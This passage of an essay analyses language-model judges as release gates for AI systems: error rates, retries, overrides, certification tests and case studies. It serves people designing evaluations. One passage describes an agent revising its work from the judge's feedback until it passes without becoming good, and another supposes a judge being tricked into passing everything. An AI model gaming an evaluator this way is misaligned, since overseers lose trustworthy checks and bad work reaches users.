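The harm from a false pass is therefore a weaker reason to use a conservative judge than it seems. When 90% of the work is good, a false pass that is ten times as harmful as a false fail justifies only a roughly neutral judge, and at 97% it justifies a lenient one. There is so little bad work to catch that a conservative judge mostly rejects good work. When only 10% is good, a conservative judge is right even if the two mistakes are equally harmful.

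*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) applies similar reasoning to judges that choose the better of two answers. It sets separate losses for a wrong choice, a tie and an unreadable reply, and the best criterion depends on how those losses compare. In one test, two strict judge settings would have passed a check that looked only for false preferences between identical answers, even though they did poorly at picking the better of two different answers. The paper does not show that weighing losses this way reduces them in actual use.

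Blocking a good system and releasing a bad one often harm different people. Factories have long faced the same problem in acceptance sampling, where a buyer inspects a sample from a batch and accepts or rejects the whole batch. The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a good batch, and the consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a bad one. The same terms apply to a gate that accepts or rejects a whole system. Suppose the gate requires 90 passes out of 100 tasks, a good system does 95% of its work well, and a bad one does 80% well. With a perfect judge, the producer's risk is about 1% and the consumer's risk is about 0.6%.

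Replacing the perfect judge with one that has a recall of 85% and a false-pass rate of 2% reduces the consumer's risk to almost nothing but raises the producer's risk to 99%. The gate is very safe, but teams may not keep using one that blocks nearly every acceptable release.

### How people respond to false fails

Someone whose work fails can submit it again. If a judge passes 2% of bad work and its errors are independent across tries, bad work submitted five times has a 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, chance of passing at least once. To keep that chance at 2%, the judge would need a false-pass rate of about 0.4% on each try.

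Retries can reverse the bias. The judge in the table of 200 answers passes 60% of good answers and 5% of bad ones on a single try. If each answer gets up to five independent tries, it passes 99% of good answers and 23% of bad ones. The value of c falls from 0.7 for a single try to about −0.8 with retries, so the gate is lenient even though the judge is conservative. On the same mix of good and bad answers, precision falls from 94.7% to 86.8%.

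Assuming that verdicts on repeated submissions are independent can overstate or understate the chance of a pass. A rule-based checker gives identical work the same verdict every time, so resubmitting it unchanged gains nothing. An agent that revises its work using the judge's comments may pass more often than it would if the verdicts were independent, since it can learn what the judge accepts without making the work good.

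A second check helps if the work has to pass both. *Bounded Loops* (2026) proves this for AI agents that keep working until a gate passes their result. If a fixed check, such as a test suite, and a language-model judge must both pass the work, every false pass is one the fixed check would have made alone. This holds however bad the judge is, even if someone tricks it into passing everything. If either pass is enough, the judge can only add false passes, because it can pass bad work that the fixed check would have rejected.

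The proof covers each submission separately. When a judge rejects good work, the agent has to try again, and each new attempt gives bad work another chance to pass both checks. Adding a very strict judge to a loop with unlimited attempts is therefore less safe than the theorem might suggest.

People can also overrule the judge, and careless overrides can undo the benefit of its strictness. In the table of 200 answers, 48 of the 124 fails are wrong, so a reviewer would soon learn that many fails can be ignored. If the reviewer then passes a third of the fails without looking closely, recall rises from 60% to 73%, but the false-pass rate rises from 5% to 37% and precision falls to 75%.

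MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools serve millions of teachers, has published an unusually detailed account of its false fails. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 automated evaluators that each check for one kind of failure, such as excessive praise or a false claim. A fail puts the case in a queue for an analyst, who may recommend a change to the product, but it does not block the reply. Over six months the evaluators produced about 140,000 fails, and a second language model agreed with only 6% of them.

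The team then ran the 21 evaluators on 2,482 invented cases, which produced roughly 52,000 verdicts, and checked the fails. Only 24 of the 4,002 fails were deserved, a precision of 0.6% (the paper counts a fail as the positive verdict). The evaluators were not especially strict, since they wrongly failed good cases only about 8% of the time. But real failures were so rare that the wrong fails still far outnumbered the deserved ones.

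MagicSchool responded by loosening the evaluators. A case now fails only if the same judge fails it on every run, with up to five runs per case. The team also chose a judge model for each evaluator and rewrote many of the instructions to reserve a fail for clear, serious problems. On the same 2,482 cases, fails dropped to 88, of which 43 (49%) were deserved.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on the 2,482 cases | 4,002 | 88 |
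| Deserved fails | 24 | 43 |
| Share of fails deserved | 0.6% | 49% |
| Severe failures caught, range across evaluators | 73–100% | 100% |

The improvement is too large to be an artefact, but the exact figures are uncertain. The team checked the first set of fails partly with fixed rules and the second entirely by hand, so some of the rise from 24 to 43 could come from the change in checking method. They also tuned the evaluators on the same cases they report results for. The severe failures in the last row are 570 invented, deliberately obvious examples. The smallest set has 12 examples, so catching all of them is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%. Nobody measured how many moderate failures now get through.

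Rohlfs and colleagues describe wasted time. The paper's title suggests that the analysts also stopped paying attention, but the paper does not report this, and it cites research on product warnings which found that frequent warnings can make people more vigilant. The case shows that an organisation may loosen a strict judge. Rohlfs and colleagues add that requiring every run to fail would be wrong for a filter between students and a chatbot, where one lenient verdict could let harm through.

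### Resetting the bar for a whole system

The 99% producer's risk has a simple cause. A judge with a recall of 85% gives a perfect system an average score of 85%, so no system can reach a 90% bar except by luck. The formula for the judged pass rate gives the score to expect from a system whose work is exactly 90% good:

0.02 + (0.85 − 0.02) × 0.9 = 76.7%

Lowering the bar from 90 passes out of 100 to the equivalent 77 reduces the producer's risk from 99% to about 14%, with a consumer's risk of about 4%. Both risks are still well above those with a perfect judge, because the judge's mistakes make the two systems harder to tell apart. Testing on more tasks would reduce both.

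This calculation treats the recall and the false-pass rate as known. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, developed a test that allows for the fact that they are estimates. It limits the chance of false certification, which means approving a system that does not meet the requirement. (Their "positive" is a failure.) In the notation used here, the steps are:

1. Choose the required share of good work, θ₀, and the acceptable chance of false certification, usually 5%.
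2. Have people label a small sample of outputs, run the judge on the same sample, and estimate t and f.
3. Convert the requirement into a judged pass rate, p₀ = f + (t − f)θ₀.
4. Add a margin for uncertainty. For a 5% chance of false certification, the bar becomes p₀ + 1.645 × √[p₀(1 − p₀)/n + θ₀²t(1 − t)/m₁ + (1 − θ₀)²f(1 − f)/m₀], with n judged outputs, m₁ labelled good ones and m₀ labelled bad ones.
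5. Run the judge on the n outputs and certify the system only if its pass rate is above the bar.

Suppose the judge passes 340 of 400 labelled good outputs and 2 of 100 bad ones, and then marks another 10,000 outputs. The margin is 2.7 points and the bar is 79.4%. To reach that score on average, about 93% of a system's outputs must be good. Uncertainty in recall accounts for about 93% of the variance under the square root. With only 40 labelled good outputs and the same estimates, the margin would be 8.4 points and the bar 85.1%, which even a perfect system would usually miss.

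A conservative judge is poorly suited to this test. When the requirement is high, nearly all the work is good, so errors on good work matter most, and a conservative judge often makes them. Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which the test is more likely to certify a good system than a test that uses human labels alone. If 95% of a system's work is good, the requirement is 90% and the judge passes 2% of bad work, the judge's recall must be above about 95%. At a recall of 85%, the test needs more than three times as many labels as the labels-only test to do equally well. With a lenient judge whose two error rates are swapped, so that it passes 98% of good work and 15% of bad, the test would need about 38% as many labels as with the conservative one.

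Feng and colleagues ran experiments on online comments marked for abuse and on a chatbot's replies to unsafe requests. The test kept false certification to about 5%. When the judge was accurate, the test certified good systems more often than human labels alone did, though prediction-powered inference usually certified them more often still. Feng and colleagues accept this disadvantage because their method shows how good the judge is, which helps an evaluator choose one. An ideal version of the test that knows the judge's true error rates always did better, so having to estimate those rates makes the test less effective.

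In their abstract, Feng and colleagues claim to control false certification with finite samples, but their theorem is slightly weaker because it adds error terms that shrink as the samples grow. They warn that the approximation can lose accuracy when failures are rare or labels very few, which is usually the case when certifying a good system. They also recommend choosing the judge on different labels from the ones used in the test.

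### When the next system is different

A margin for sampling error does not protect a release gate if the judge grades the new system's work differently. Underestimating recall is the dangerous mistake, because it sets the adjusted bar too low. In the table, the bar stays at 76.7%, which assumes a recall of 85%, while the judge's true recall on the new system varies.

| True recall on the new system | Share of good work that scores 76.7% |
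|---|---|
| 80% | 95.8% |
| 85% | 90.0% |
| 90% | 84.9% |
| 95% | 80.3% |
| 100% | 76.2% |

If the judge recognises 95% of the new system's good work, a system whose work is only about 80% good can reach an adjusted bar meant to require 90%. The unadjusted 90% bar did not allow this. Correcting for a conservative judge makes the gate usable, but it also removes the safety margin that the judge's false fails had provided.

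Recall can easily come out too low if the annotators were too lenient or the labels come from an older system whose good answers were harder to recognise.

The results of Pulipaka and colleagues show recall changing between systems. In the human check, their judge passed 75% of acceptable replies, with a 95% interval of about 57% to 89%. But it passed 98.5% of GPT-5.2's replies on a single attempt at each of the 200 questions in that part of the benchmark. A judge that passes good replies more often than bad ones can't have an overall pass rate above its recall, so its recall on GPT-5.2's replies must have been close to 98.5% or higher. Someone who used the 75% recall and 15% false-pass rate to convert a requirement of 90% good replies into a pass rate would set the bar at 69%. If the judge's recall were 98.5%, a system with 65% good replies would reach that bar.

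CORE-Bench shows change in the other direction. When its maintainers built it, the best agents solved about 20% of the tasks, and a grader with a recall of 82% would have taken less than four points off their scores. The same recall takes 17 points off a system that solves 95%. The maintainers also think that stronger agents exposed new faults by solving tasks in unplanned ways, so recall probably fell. Nadgir and colleagues likewise found that many errors were hard to see until agents got far enough to run into them, so calibrating the grader on weak systems would have made it look sound.

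The judge can change too. At MagicSchool, a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy evaluator, and the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in one day. The product had not become worse, but the team had to investigate to find that out. A smaller shift could have gone unnoticed. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends rechecking a judge's calibration whenever the provider updates the model, and using such judges for screening rather than to make the final decision when the stakes are high.

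For a gate on a whole system, it is practical to label some of the new system's own outputs before each release decision. This costs money every time, but it is the only one of these measures that would detect a change in recall before the decision.

### Referring doubtful cases to a person

A gate can pass the clear successes, fail the clear failures and refer the rest to a person. The judge described earlier that can answer "cannot tell" has a recall of 60% if every abstention counts as a fail. It abstains on 56 items (40 good answers and 16 bad ones), so a person would have to check 28% of all items. If the reviewer gets them all right, recall rises to 93% and the false-pass rate stays at 5%. If the reviewer is right nine times in ten, recall is 90% and the false-pass rate is 7%.

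Anthropic advises instructing a language-model judge to return "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide. An instruction alone does not set the error rate, though. *LabourCrew* (2026), which describes a system that answers questions about labour law, compared two ways of deciding whether to release an answer. False accepts exceeded the target when a language model accepted or rejected each answer, but stayed within it when the system released only answers whose numerical trust score was above a calibrated threshold.

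Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, work out such thresholds for judges that check factual answers without a reference answer. The judge gives a verdict, and the method measures the uncertainty from the probabilities the judge assigned to the possible verdicts. If the uncertainty is low enough, the verdict stands. Otherwise the system searches the web, gives the judge the top three results and asks again. If the uncertainty is still too high, the judge abstains, and the item should go to a person.

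The researchers use labelled questions to set the two uncertainty thresholds. For each pair of thresholds, they count the verdicts that would stand and the errors among them, and calculate an upper limit on the true error rate that should hold with 95% confidence. From the pairs whose upper limit is within the chosen target, they keep the one that lets the most verdicts stand. Across 32 combinations of judge, answering model and question set, the average error rate on new questions never exceeded the target.

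The share of verdicts that stand depends heavily on the target error rate. With a 20% target, the web search raised that share from 7% to 82% for one judge on a set of real search queries. With a 5% target, the share was no more than 1% for any judge on those queries, and the best result on any question set was 21%. A gate with a target of 5% or less would therefore send most of the work to people, at least with judges this small (4 to 14 billion parameters).

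Another problem is that this guarantee limits all wrong verdicts together, while a release gate mainly needs to limit false passes. Suppose 1,000 verdicts stand, 100 of them passes, and 50 of the 1,000 are wrong. The error rate is 5%, as guaranteed, but if all 50 errors are false passes, half of the released work is bad. Calibrating a separate threshold on the passes alone would fix this.

Two smaller doubts remain. The proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the method searches many pairs and keeps the best, so Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter version that corrects for the search. The labels in their main results came from another language model with access to the official answers. They also did not test the human review step, so their results show how much work would need review but not how well the review would go.

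### Release decisions on record

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) gives one of the few complete records of an automated release gate, used on a marketing assistant made of several cooperating AI agents and still in internal testing. Each new build had to meet five thresholds: 80% of tasks successful, context kept in 90% of research conversations, 95% of safety tests passed, sources cited in 80% of the answers that needed them, and nearly all replies within 15 seconds. A build that met all five went forward. A build that fell below 70% of any threshold was sent back, and anything in between was held for an engineer.

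In 38 runs over four weeks, the gate promoted the build 36 times and rejected it twice. Both rejections came in the first two runs, when only 50% of the relevant answers cited sources. Maiorano concludes that the gate was effective, partly because removing the citation measure would have let both bad builds through.

That is weak evidence for the gate as a whole. The two builds count as severe failures because of the gate's own verdict, so the comparison can't reveal a bad build that the gate missed. Two rejections are also far too few to estimate an error rate. Task success never fell below 91.5%, so the 80% bar for it was never tested. Safety scores were much closer to their bar, with most runs at 96% or 97% against a requirement of 95%. If the safety checker had wrongly failed another 3% of good replies, most of the promoted builds would have waited for an engineer. A language-model judge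 that marked 60 of the same cases hardly agreed with the gate (Cohen's kappa of 0.13). Maiorano attributes this to the gate catching slow replies and routing errors that don't show in the text. That is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether the gate or the judge was right about quality.

To assess a gate like this from outside, a reader needs its graders' recall and false-pass rate on the kind of work being released. MagicSchool does not have those figures for ordinary use. It publishes how often its evaluators flag a problem and how many obvious failures they catch, but it did not validate them against human labels on real traffic, and it keeps the full instructions and the severe test cases private. CORE-Bench's maintainers complain that most published model evaluations do not disclose the scaffold, even though changing it raised one model's score from 42% to 78%. If a report says that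 a system scored 88% against a bar of 90% but omits the scaffold and the grader's error rates, a reader can't tell whether the system, its scaffold or the grader fell short.
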